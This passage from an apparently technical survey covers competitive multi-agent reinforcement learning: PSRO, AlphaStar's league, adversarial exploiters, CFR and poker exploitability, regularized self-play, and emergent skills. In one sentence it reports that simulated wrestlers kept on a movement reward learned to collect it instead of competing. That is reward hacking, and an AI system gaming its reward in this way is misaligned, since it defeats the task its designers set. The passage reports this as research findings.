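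Fictitious self-play applies the idea to neural networks. The trainer saves copies of the agent as it learns and draws the agent's opponents evenly from all of them. After weeks of training, the agent learns almost nothing from many of these games, because it is only beating its weak early versions again.

### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight. Lanctot and colleagues' method, policy-space response oracles or PSRO, works out which of them deserve more. It repeats four steps:

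1. Play every policy in one player's population against every policy in the other's, and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the choice of a policy as a single move in a small game with those payoffs, and compute a mixture for each player, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to beat the opponent's mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population and start again.

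The "oracle" in the name is the learner in step 3, which supplies a best response on request. If each player's population holds only rock, the method takes three rounds to solve rock-paper-scissors:

| Population | Equilibrium within it | Exploitability in the full game | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | 0 | None that gains |

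In rock-paper-scissors, adding paper to a population that contains only rock doesn't reduce exploitability. Paper never loses to either move, so the computed mixture plays only paper, which scissors beats every time. The computed mixture becomes unexploitable only once the population contains all three moves. A population can therefore gain members that beat all the existing ones without becoming harder for outsiders to exploit.

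Several training methods are versions of PSRO that differ only in the mixture used in step 3. Putting all the weight on the opponent's newest saved policy gives a chain of best responses, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Equal weight on all the saved policies gives fictitious play. An equilibrium mixture gives an older method called double oracle. If every best response is exact, double oracle reaches an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, though in the worst case it must first add every policy in the game.

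In a large game, the best responses are only approximate. Any weakness that the learner in step 3 misses stays in the mixture, just as a failed attack leaves an agent's exploitability unknown. Lanctot and colleagues also saw that an agent trained only against an equilibrium mixture never practises against policies the equilibrium leaves out, so they gave every policy in the population some minimum probability.

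They tested a faster variant that trains a fixed number of levels at the same time, each against a mixture of the opponent's policies at lower levels. With ten levels, the share of reward that agents lost in laser tag when paired with strangers fell from 34 to 6 percent on the smallest map, from 61 to 13 on the middle one and from 72 to 15 on the largest. On the largest map, the loss was 16 percent with five levels and 25 percent with three. On the smallest and largest maps, pairs that had trained together scored slightly less than pairs of naive learners had, which suggests that part of the naive learners' reward there came from adapting to a particular partner.

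In Leduc poker, PSRO and its variant at first reduced exploitability faster than a neural version of fictitious play, which later reached lower exploitability. But PSRO and its variant won more against weak fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned to recognize and punish bad play, whereas fictitious play was converging toward a safe equilibrium.

### AlphaStar's league

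The best-known population is the league that trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. Players of the game choose one of three races, each with different units, then gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's base. They see only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

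The league had three kinds of agent, all of which started from a network that imitated human games:

- **Main agents**, one per race, were the ones DeepMind meant to use. About a third of their games were self-play, half were against past versions of any agent in the league, and the rest were against old opponents that they had trouble beating.
- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, played only against the main agents and their past versions. Their job was to find weaknesses in them, and they didn't need to be good at anything else.
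- **League exploiters**, two per race, played against past versions of everyone, looking for strategies that the whole league handled badly.

When an exploiter succeeded or ran out of time, the trainers saved a frozen copy as a permanent opponent. They then reset main exploiters, and sometimes league exploiters, to the imitation network so that they could find a different exploit next time. In effect, the league made attacks like the robot and Go ones part of training, and the victim learned to counter each one.

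The league chose past opponents by prioritized fictitious self-play, which favours those that an agent has most to learn from. Let $x$ be the agent's win rate against an opponent. One rule gives the opponent a weight of $(1-x)^2$, which favours the hardest, and another gives it $x(1-x)$, which favours even matches. With three past opponents, the chances of meeting each are:

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal weights | Favouring the hardest | Favouring even matches |
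|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Weighting the opponents in a pool cannot supply one that the pool lacks. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) used the even-match rule to train agents for a card game, but the agents whose training results it reports still won 66 to 82 percent of their training games. Most of their opponents were weaker, and moving first in every game also helped them.

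DeepMind's tests of the league's components supported its design. An agent trained only by self-play had almost as high an Elo rating as one that also played prioritized past opponents, but it did much worse against its most difficult past version. Adding main exploiters, and then league exploiters, strengthened the league further.

AlphaStar then played on the game's public server under assumed names and reached the top rank, Grandmaster, with all three races. It was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players, which is strong evidence that it could handle new opponents with their own styles. However, the players didn't know which opponent was AlphaStar, so they had little chance to study it.

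Earlier AlphaStar agents had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. In an exhibition in January 2019, MaNa played one more game, against a version that had trained for less time and had to move its view around the map as a person does. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base and withdrew them when its army came back to defend. AlphaStar kept turning its whole army around, and MaNa won.

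### New adversaries against population-trained agents

*FightLadder* (2024) introduced a set of fighting games for testing competitive training and compared five methods on one of them, Street Fighter II, with Ryu on both sides. Every population began with an agent that had trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. One of the methods, a smaller version of AlphaStar's league, had a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. The researchers then froze the best agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it.

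| Training method | Training steps, left side | Elo, left / right | New exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| League | 647 million | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 176 million | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 million | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Two naive learners | 46 million | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two naive learners, one learning faster | 51 million | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
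| Built-in opponent only | not given | not given | 99% / 99% |

By Elo, the league was a clear success on the left and close to the best on the right. But exploiters beat its agents 94 percent of the time. If the two sides are equally good, the league's agents were exploitable by at least 44 percentage points out of a possible 50. Exploiters did about as well against the naive learners, which had trained for less than a tenth as long. Each method had three runs, with error ranges of up to five points, and the table shows no evidence that the league's agents were harder to exploit than the naive learners.

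Nobody could have seen this from the league's own matches. At the stage of training for which *FightLadder* shows every pairing, the left-hand main agent beat every saved opponent except the current main agent on the right. The result doesn't carry over directly to AlphaStar, which had a much larger league and agents that learned from human games. The *FightLadder* agents were also not very strong, since the built-in opponent beat most of them.

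In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested a simpler kind of population. The agent they wanted to protect trained against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, and every opponent trained for as long as the agent. The method therefore takes $n+1$ times as much computation as training the agent alone for the same number of steps.

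Czempin and Gleave tested agents in a zero-sum version of laser tag, in which a tagged player loses a point. New adversaries needed on average less than 15 million timesteps to outperform agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million. Adversaries needed almost twice as long against agents trained with 80 opponents, but training those agents took about 81 times as much computation as self-play. Adversaries that kept training against them still eventually won on average. Against self-play agents, the adversaries' average result got worse after 20 million timesteps, but Czempin and Gleave attribute this to unstable training of the adversaries, so it is doubtful evidence that self-play made the agents robust.

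The other test was a game, Simple Push. One player, the defender, knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other, the aggressor, has to work it out from how the defender moves. Training against a population of two opponents made the aggressor clearly more robust. New adversaries needed at least as much training as the aggressor to outperform it, and twice as much gave them only a small advantage. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 did no better than two. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents an agent needs depends on how many broad strategies the game allows, and Simple Push has only a few.

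The original attack had failed on Simple Push until the researchers added a channel through which players could send each other meaningless messages, which a perfect player would ignore. Adversaries learned to confuse their victims when there were 50 or more possible messages, but not when there were fewer than 25. This supports Gleave and colleagues' suspicion that agents are easier to attack when an opponent controls more of what they observe. Part of what agents learned from training against the population in this game may therefore have been to ignore the channel.

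Even a delay can be worth the cost if the company that runs the system limits how many games each customer can play.

### Opponents from outside the league

Trainers can also widen a population with opponents that learned in some other way. Ananda Kumar tried this with Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game in which drawing the wrong card usually loses the game. Two of the training recipes, A and A-plus, used the same pool of opponents, which contained past versions of the learner and 30 fixed players. The only difference was that A-plus selected at least 40 percent of opponents from the fixed players alone.

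| | Recipe A | Recipe A-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models' average score against it | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Its score against random play | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Its score against a rule-based bot | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Average place among the 20 best trained agents | 14.0 | 17.7 |

Agents that played fixed opponents more often tended to do better against outsiders and worse within the league. Ananda Kumar explains that an agent that mostly plays copies of itself learns to beat strong players with a similar style, while one that keeps meeting different players learns to handle unfamiliar play.

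The evidence for this is thin. Ananda Kumar trained each recipe with one random seed, and only five agents from recipe A and three from A-plus reached the final comparison. The random player and the rule-based bot were among the fixed training opponents, so only the two language models were new. Both were weak, and one only broke even with random play. Agents from another recipe played only about 3 percent of their late training games against a fixed opponent, yet they held the language models to 12.4 percent, a better result than recipe A's. Training against fixed opponents therefore can't fully explain the results. Nobody trained an adversary against any of these agents, and an agent that does well against weak players may still be easy to exploit.

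A simulated drone chase gives clearer support for training against varied opponents. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, three pursuers carrying nets try to catch one evader. The researchers trained pursuers and evaders in three ways: against a scripted opponent, against only the latest learned opponent, or against the latest learned opponent in half the games and past ones in the other half, with the past opponents chosen by the rule that favours the hardest. They then tested each kind of pursuer against each kind of evader for 10,000 episodes.

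| Pursuers trained against | Caught scripted evader | Caught evader trained on latest opponents | Caught evader trained on latest and past opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader | 65% | 23% | 4% |
| Latest evader only | 69% | 51% | 23% |
| Latest and past evaders | 88% | 93% | 88% |

The pursuers trained against a script overfitted. They caught the evader they had practised with 65 percent of the time, but caught the best learned evader only 4 percent of the time, mostly because they crashed. The pursuers that had trained against past opponents did best in every column. They caught the evader from the latest-opponent training far more often than its own training partners did. Here, training against past opponents made the pursuers both stronger and more general, with no sign of a trade-off. However, all the evaders came from the same project, and none had trained specifically to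 beat the finished pursuers.

### Losing moves in mid-training

Two studies from 2026 change the game instead of the opponent by removing some of one player's moves while both players are learning. A robot could lose moves in the same way if a motor failed. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) tests this in Kuhn poker. Halfway through training, one player lost the ability to bet or call, so it had to check and then fold to any bet. Its average result fell from −0.04 to −0.93 chips per hand within about four hands. When the player kept one choice, whether to call or fold to a bet, its average result fell only to −0.07.

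The collapse occurs because the opponent's best response to a player that always folds is to bet every time, which wins one chip per hand. In this experiment the opponent made a random move 15 percent of the time. Half of those moves were checks, and hands that both players check come out even on average, so the expected loss is 0.925 chips per hand.

Kujur also tried PSRO. With a population of five policies, the restricted player lost 0.42 chips per hand, and Kujur concludes that variety limits the loss. But this player has no decisions left, so its exploitability is the same whatever method trains it. A smaller loss means only that the opponent learned to exploit it less. Kujur also claims that larger populations help more, but in the paper's own figures the loss rises from 0.28 with three policies to 0.60 with fifteen.

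In the companion study, *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), a second learner chooses which of the victim's moves to remove. This does much more harm than removing moves at random. In the largest poker game tested, the victim lost 3.00 chips per hand instead of 0.63. Kujur reports that self-play makes the harm worse, with a loss of 0.98 in Kuhn poker versus 0.84 against a fixed opponent, but the error ranges overlap. Practice with randomly missing moves reduced the loss in Leduc poker from 2.45 to 1.82, again with overlapping ranges. The study did not test populations of opponents, so it remains unclear whether training against varied opponents prepares an agent for losing some of its own abilities.

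### OpenAI Five in public

Self-play has also produced agents that played well against thousands of unfamiliar opponents. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five "heroes" with different powers fight over a map for about 45 minutes. After ten months of self-play training, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for several days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams.

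OpenAI Five's opponents were all copies of one policy, but they didn't all play alike. The two sides could form about 4.9 million different line-ups from the 17 heroes allowed, and each line-up calls for different tactics, so OpenAI Five had to cope with a great range of situations. Limiting the game to 17 heroes, out of more than a hundred in the full version, also made the problem easier.

In the public games, people tried to find OpenAI Five's weaknesses and could play it repeatedly. Only 29 teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. Some of these teams may simply have been good, and others may have found a weakness to exploit. But the public played a few thousand games, far fewer than the millions an adversary plays against its victim. OpenAI did not release the network, so outside researchers could not train an adversary against it.

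OpenAI's 2017 program for one-on-one Dota learned by self-play and beat leading professionals. When OpenAI let other players try, some soon beat it with odd tactics that had evidently not come up in training, as *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes. One was to lure the program's computer-controlled soldiers into a long chase around the map while the player's own soldiers wore down the program's tower.

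### Self-play on the road

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely by self-play in simulation, with no recordings of human drivers. Their simulator produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one eight-GPU machine, and the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training. It outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including scenarios recorded from real traffic. In the researchers' own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

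A single network drove every vehicle in training, but it received different instructions for each one. The researchers varied the vehicles' size and handling, as well as rewards such as the penalties for leaving the lane or braking hard. The network therefore trained against both cautious and aggressive drivers, all versions of itself. This gives much of the variety of a population without the need to train many networks.

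Driving is also less adversarial than poker or Go. Everyone on the road wants to avoid a crash, so a driver gains little from another's mistakes, and self-play doesn't reward agents for seeking them out. The policy still has to follow the right conventions, and it did this well enough to drive among recorded human traffic, perhaps partly because the simulated roads had lanes and traffic lights. These left fewer choices to arbitrary agreement than the narrow road with two equally good sides.

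None of the three benchmarks includes a driver trained to make this policy crash, though such drivers are a realistic test. According to Czempin and Gleave, Kuutti and colleagues (2021) trained vehicles to cause collisions with driving policies that had learned by imitation. The vehicles succeeded even when the researchers counted only collisions the victim could have prevented. The researchers then made the policies more robust by training them further against a group of such attackers.

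## Learning rules that aim at unexploitable play

Training an agent against more opponents helps only if they include ones that could exploit it. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent can instead use a learning rule that leads towards a Nash equilibrium. No opponent, including one nobody has thought of, can exploit an equilibrium strategy.

### Regret matching

One of the simplest such rules is regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. After each round, the player works out how much more each move would have earned than the one it made, and adds the difference to a running total $R_j$ for that move. It then plays move $j$ with probability

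$$p_j=\frac{\max(R_j,0)}{\sum_k\max(R_k,0)},$$

or picks at random if no total is positive.

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors begins with scissors and loses to rock, for a payoff of −1. Rock would have tied, so its regret is 1. Paper would have won, so its regret is 2. In the next round the player therefore chooses rock with probability one third, paper with probability two thirds, and scissors never. Suppose it plays paper and loses to scissors. Rock would have earned 2 more and scissors 1 more, so the total regrets are now 3 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors. The player's new probabilities are one half for rock, one third for paper and one sixth for scissors.

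These mixed strategies fluctuate and are easy to exploit. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) points out that an opponent who knows the rule can make the same calculations and exploit each bias before the player's regrets correct it. But if both players use regret matching in a two-player zero-sum game, their average policies converge to an equilibrium, for the same reason as with other low-regret rules.

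The result depends on whether the training partner is also learning. Neller and Lanctot also run the rule against a fixed opponent that plays rock 40 percent of the time and the other moves 30 percent each. The average policy approaches always playing paper, which wins 0.1 per game on average against this opponent but would lose every game to an opponent that always plays scissors.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

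A plan for a whole game of poker has to say what to do with every hand after every sequence of bets. Even Leduc poker has more than $10^{86}$ such plans, far too many to keep a regret total for each. But it has only 288 information sets, which are groups of situations that look the same to the player who has to act. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that it is enough to keep a total for each action at each information set. Their method, counterfactual regret minimization or CFR, runs regret matching separately at every one. The total for action $a$ at information set $I$ is

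$$R_T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t(I)\,\bigl[u_t(I,a)-u_t(I)\bigr],$$

where $u_t(I,a)$ is the player's expected payoff from taking $a$ there in round $t$, and $u_t(I)$ is its expected payoff from following its current policy. The weight $q_t(I)$ is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to $I$ if the player did everything it could to get there. This "if" is what makes the regret counterfactual. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping these separate regrets low also keeps the regret for the whole game low, so the average policies approach equilibrium.

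Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck is a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player can check or bet one more chip. If the first player bets, the second calls or folds. If the first player checks, the second can check or bet. If both check, the higher card wins. If the second player bets, the first calls or folds.

Suppose the first player has checked with a queen, faces a bet, and currently always folds. The second player bets with every king and half of its jacks. The chance of facing a bet from a king is 1/6 and from a jack is 1/12, so $q=1/4$. Folding loses one chip. Calling loses two chips to a king and wins two from a jack, which averages −2/3 because the bet is twice as likely to come from a king. The regret for not calling therefore grows by $\tfrac14(-\tfrac23+1)=\tfrac1{12}$, and the first player starts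 to call. Bluffing with a jack then becomes less profitable, so the second player's regret updates make it bluff less. If it bluffs with exactly a third of its jacks, calling and folding both average −1, and the first player has no reason to prefer either.

The second player bluffs at that rate in every equilibrium of the game, according to *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), and wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If it stopped bluffing and changed nothing else, the first player could safely fold its queen to every bet, and the second player would lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against a best response. Because never bluffing is exploitable, a learner that only adds up regrets ends up bluffing.

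### How close poker programs came to equilibrium

In *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game with fixed bet sizes. They used CFR+, a version of CFR that never lets a regret total fall below zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time can be played again as soon as it proves useful. They also found that the exploitability of the latest policies regularly approached zero, so they could use those policies directly without averaging.

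The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines and produced a policy with an exploitability of 0.000986 big blinds per game. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) To judge whether that was small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Luck moves the result of a single game by about 5 big blinds, so even this opponent couldn't reliably show that a policy was exploitable if its exploitability was below

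$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{200\times12\times365\times70}}\approx0.00105.$$

No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, was much further from a solution. The best programs of the time applied CFR to a smaller version of the game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they matched each real situation to the nearest one in the smaller game. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how exploitable this shortcut made the programs.

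Their attack, local best response, needs access to the program's policy. It uses that policy and the program's bets to calculate the exact probability of each hand the program might hold. It then takes the action that would earn the most if neither side bet again. This strategy is crude but legal, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

| Program | Most the attack won, in big blinds per hand |
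|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4.02 |
| Act1 2016 | 3.30 |
| For comparison: folding every hand | 0.75 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 computer poker championship, where less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs. Each would lose at least four times as much against the opponent best able to exploit it as it would by folding every hand. Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten it.

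Most of the weakness came from treating different hands as identical. But a program that distinguished every hand was still exploitable, because it had planned for only a few bet sizes. Its exploitability was just 0.09 big blinds per hand against opponents limited to those sizes. When Lisý and Bowling expanded the attack's options to 56 bets, it won 2.4 big blinds per hand. CFR's guarantee applies only to the game it solves, and opponents may play a different one.

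These results are for programs from 2016. Libratus has since beaten top professionals at no-limit hold'em, but such a match doesn't measure exploitability either.

### Pulling each update towards a reference policy

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) requires a table of regrets and, in its basic form, an average over past policies. Neither suits a large neural network, and developers want the latest policy itself to be hard to exploit. One solution is to pull each update towards a reference policy, which dampens the cycling between strategies that plain self-play produces.

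Matching pennies shows how. In continuous time, the matcher's bias towards heads, $x$, and the mismatcher's bias, $y$, circle the equilibrium at zero for ever. Add a pull of strength $\lambda$ towards reference biases $\hat x$ and $\hat y$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=y+\lambda(\hat x-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-x+\lambda(\hat y-y).$$

The players now spiral inwards and stop at a distance from equilibrium equal to the reference's distance multiplied by $\lambda/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$. They therefore reach equilibrium only if the reference is the equilibrium. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a reference at distance 0.3, they stop at distance 0.13, and further training with the same reference won't bring them closer.

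The trainer can fix this by repeatedly making the stopping point the new reference. The players next stop at 0.06, then at 0.03, and after five rounds at about 0.005. Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) uses this idea. It keeps a snapshot of the policy as its reference for a set number of updates, then replaces it with the current policy. DeepMind used R-NaD to train DeepNash, its program for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces.

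In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) tests a reference that moves continuously, the running average of the agent's own past policies. Savcı proves that this makes the latest policy converge if it starts close enough to an equilibrium that uses every move. Convergence from any starting point is still a conjecture, and it covers only a weak pull toward the average. In larger matrix games, a strong pull made the policy and its average converge to each other while the policy was still exploitable.

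A moving reference can also do harm if it falls too far behind the current policy, because it then pulls the agent back toward old mistakes. A snapshot's age rises from zero to twice its average, while a suitable running average stays at a constant age. In a coin-collecting game where both references had the same average age, 10 of 40 runs with snapshots became exploitable, compared with none of 40 with the running average. Across all the settings tested, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (25 versus 32 percent), and the two methods performed equally well when tuned. Savcı did not test the full training schedule that DeepNash used.

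More interesting for the question of robustness is where the pull helped. Savcı trained agents on four board games, froze them, and trained a new opponent against each. The opponent's win rates were:

| Game | Against GARIP | Against R-NaD | Against plain self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 79% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 94% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 25% |
| Hex | 92% | 89% | 93% |

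In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, plain self-play produced the agent that was hardest to exploit, and that agent also beat the GARIP agent in 59 percent of their games. Its exploitability fell steadily throughout training, so there was no cycling for the moving reference to correct. In Hex, no method learned to play robustly. Savcı concludes that a moving reference helps only when plain self-play leads to cycling and the game is not too hard for the learner.

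This fits the theory, but only one of the six environments compared was a game where plain self-play converged. The evidence for cycling in Connect Four and Othello is that exploitability stayed high during training, which could also happen if the learner was stuck, as it was in Hex. The new opponents trained for only 400 updates, so opponents trained for longer might have beaten the GARIP agents too.

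### PATROL and the assumptions behind its proof

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) searches for an equilibrium for the simulated robots that adversaries had beaten by lying down. It keeps several pairs of policies, with one policy in each pair for each side. In each round, every policy trains against whichever opponent in the collection currently does best against it. This is meant to close the gap between the most a player can secure and the least its opponent can hold it to, which are equal at equilibrium.

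The experiments compared PATROL with three kinds of self-play in the four robot games, Pong and StarCraft II, using adversaries trained against the resulting policies. Averaged over runs, no adversary beat a PATROL policy more often than that policy's own training partner did. Adversaries beat the self-play policies more often than those policies' training partners had. PATROL took about 1.8 times as long to train as self-play.

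Guo and colleagues describe the defence as provable, but their convergence proof makes several assumptions:

- The game has two players with exactly opposed rewards, who act at the same time.
- A player's expected reward changes smoothly as either policy changes.
- The learning rate stays within certain bounds.
- The network that estimates future rewards is accurate.
- The collection is large enough to contain a true best response to each policy when training ends.

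The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because an adversarial policy is dangerous precisely when the training opponents include nothing like it. The experiments used only two policies per side. In rock-paper-scissors, a collection of rock and paper makes constant paper look safe, as it did in the early rounds of PSRO. The robot results are therefore good evidence that PATROL resists the attacks tested, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it resists others. Guo and colleagues also state that the guarantee doesn't extend to turn-based games such as Go and poker.

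### The price of safety

An equilibrium policy may gain nothing from an opponent's mistakes. Murgoci and colleagues calculated what one equilibrium policy for Kuhn poker wins from several weak players, averaged over both seats, and what a best response would win:

| Opponent | Equilibrium policy, chips per hand | Best response, chips per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Folder: never bets or calls | 0.14 | 1.00 |
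| Calling station: calls too much | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Maniac: always bets with a jack or king | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Nit: bets and calls only with a king | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The nit, a poker player who never bluffs, loses nothing by this against an equilibrium player, who calls just often enough to make bluffing and not bluffing equally good. To exploit the nit, a player has to fold more and bluff more, and can then lose to an opponent that plays differently.

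A trainer can choose how much of this risk to take by using restricted Nash responses, which Johanson and colleagues proposed in 2007. The method assumes that the opponent follows a known model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the agent. The agent's policy is its equilibrium strategy in this modified game. At $p=0$ it is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model.

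Take the player from earlier who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each:

| Confidence in the model, $p$ | Policy | Wins against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle policy gets two thirds of the possible winnings with one third of the maximum risk. Some compromises therefore offer a much better ratio of winnings to risk than a full best response, but in this game any policy that wins more than the equilibrium policy can also be exploited.

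Another approach is to work out during play what kind of opponent the agent is facing. AlphaExploitem, the agent that Murgoci and colleagues built, reads a record of all its earlier hands against the current opponent. It trained against strong and old versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players. Its average winnings in Leduc poker, in big blinds per hand, were:

| Opponents | Equilibrium policy | AlphaExploitem without the record | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
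|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 flawed players met in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| 12 new flawed players | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

The record roughly doubled AlphaExploitem's winnings, even against players it had never met. Murgoci and colleagues also report that it nearly broke even with an equilibrium policy, and take this as a sign that learning to exploit weak players hadn't weakened it against good ones. But that test can't show whether AlphaExploitem is safe. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper also breaks even with the equilibrium policy, despite being easy to exploit. They don't report AlphaExploitem's own exploitability, and none of the flawed players adapted to it. An opponent could bet only with strong hands until the agent began folding too much, and then start bluffing.

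### More players, or partly shared interests

With three players, an equilibrium policy can lose even if the game is zero-sum. Suppose each player shows heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a chip. If all three choose at random, they break even on average, and none can gain by changing its policy alone. But if two of them agree to show the same side, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of one chip per game. If they pick their shared side at random, the third player can't do anything to reduce that loss. The equilibrium protected the third player only against one opponent changing its policy at a time. Still, Pluribus played multiplayer poker at a superhuman level, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't rule out strong play.

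Mixed motives weaken the guarantee even with two players. Neller and Lanctot give the example of Monica, who wants to see a film, and Gary, who wants to watch football. Monica gets 2 and Gary 1 if they both go to the film, Monica gets 1 and Gary 2 if they both go to the football, and each gets nothing if they go to different places. Both outings are equilibria, but if Monica learned her part in one and Gary his part in the other, both get nothing. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favourite two thirds of the time, and Monica expects 2/3. If Gary instead always goes to the football, the same policy earns her only 1/3. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium player's expected payoff can't fall below its equilibrium value, whatever the opponent does.

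Low regret also guarantees less here, because the proof that average policies approach equilibrium requires one player's gain to equal the other's loss. Otherwise, regret matching leads only to a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal, or, for the simple version above, to a looser form of one. For example, Monica and Gary could toss a coin to choose the outing and would then average 1.5 each, but neither could use their half of that arrangement with a new partner who hasn't seen the coin.

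## Arms races that teach skills, and arms races that are gamed

An equilibrium strategy for poker is useful only for playing poker, but researchers often use competitive training to teach agents broader skills, such as balance, tool use or careful reasoning. Whether agents pick up these skills while trying to beat each other depends on what they have to learn to win.

### How an opponent sets the difficulty

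Suppose an agent gets a reward only for winning. It learns by comparing the games it won with the games it lost, so a batch of games that all end the same way teaches it little. If it wins each game with probability $p$, a batch of eight games contains at least one win and one loss with probability

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8.$$

That is 99 percent for evenly matched players, 57 percent for an agent that wins one game in ten, and 8 percent for an agent that wins one in a hundred. An agent therefore learns little at first from playing a fixed expert, and it soon learns nothing useful from playing a fixed beginner. A copy of the agent stays evenly matched with it however strong it gets, so self-play adjusts the difficulty without anyone having to design a series of lessons, which researchers call a curriculum.

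Two agents trained against each other can keep an even win rate whether both are improving, staying the same or cycling through the same strategies, so their progress has to be measured another way.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained the simulated wrestlers, kickers and runners that Gleave and colleagues later attacked. A humanoid that can't stand never wins by accident, so the agents couldn't start learning from contest results alone. The researchers first rewarded basic movements such as standing and walking, then faded this reward out over roughly the first 10 to 15 percent of training, after which only the contest result counted. Agents that kept the movement reward throughout learned to collect it instead of competing. The wrestlers just stood and moved towards the centre of the ring, and the kicker carried the ball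 towards the goal.

The agents that competed to win learned skills nobody had rewarded directly. Runners ducked under a blocker's raised arms, kickers feinted, and one wrestler stepped aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. Some of this skill carried over to a task with no opponent. When Bansal and colleagues exposed a wrestler to simulated wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps in the lightest wind, compared with 179 for an agent trained to walk alone. In the strongest wind, the figures were 123 and 95. The comparison favours the wrestler because walking is little preparation for being pushed, but neither agent had trained in wind.

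The choice of opponents mattered a good deal. Bansal and colleagues trained four sumo agents for each body, which differed only in how far back their opponents came from, and then matched them against each other. These were the average win rates for three of them:

| Opponents in training | Humanoid | Four-legged ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent half of all versions | 63% | 36% |
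| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version did worst in both games. But training against versions from the whole history was not best for the humanoids, probably because their earliest versions fell over on their own, so opponents learned nothing from them. An ant that moves at random can still get in its opponent's way on a small arena.

Wrestlers from this project stayed upright in wind, which they had not encountered in training, yet one of them fell over in most of its games against Gleave and colleagues' kneeling adversary. Competition had taught them balance, which is a general skill, without teaching them to cope with every kind of opponent.

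### Hide-and-seek, phase by phase

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2019, described in *Emergent tool use*. A team of hiders tries to stay out of sight of a team of seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. Agents can move objects and lock them in place. Each hider earns 1 point when the whole team is hidden and loses 1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents get no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

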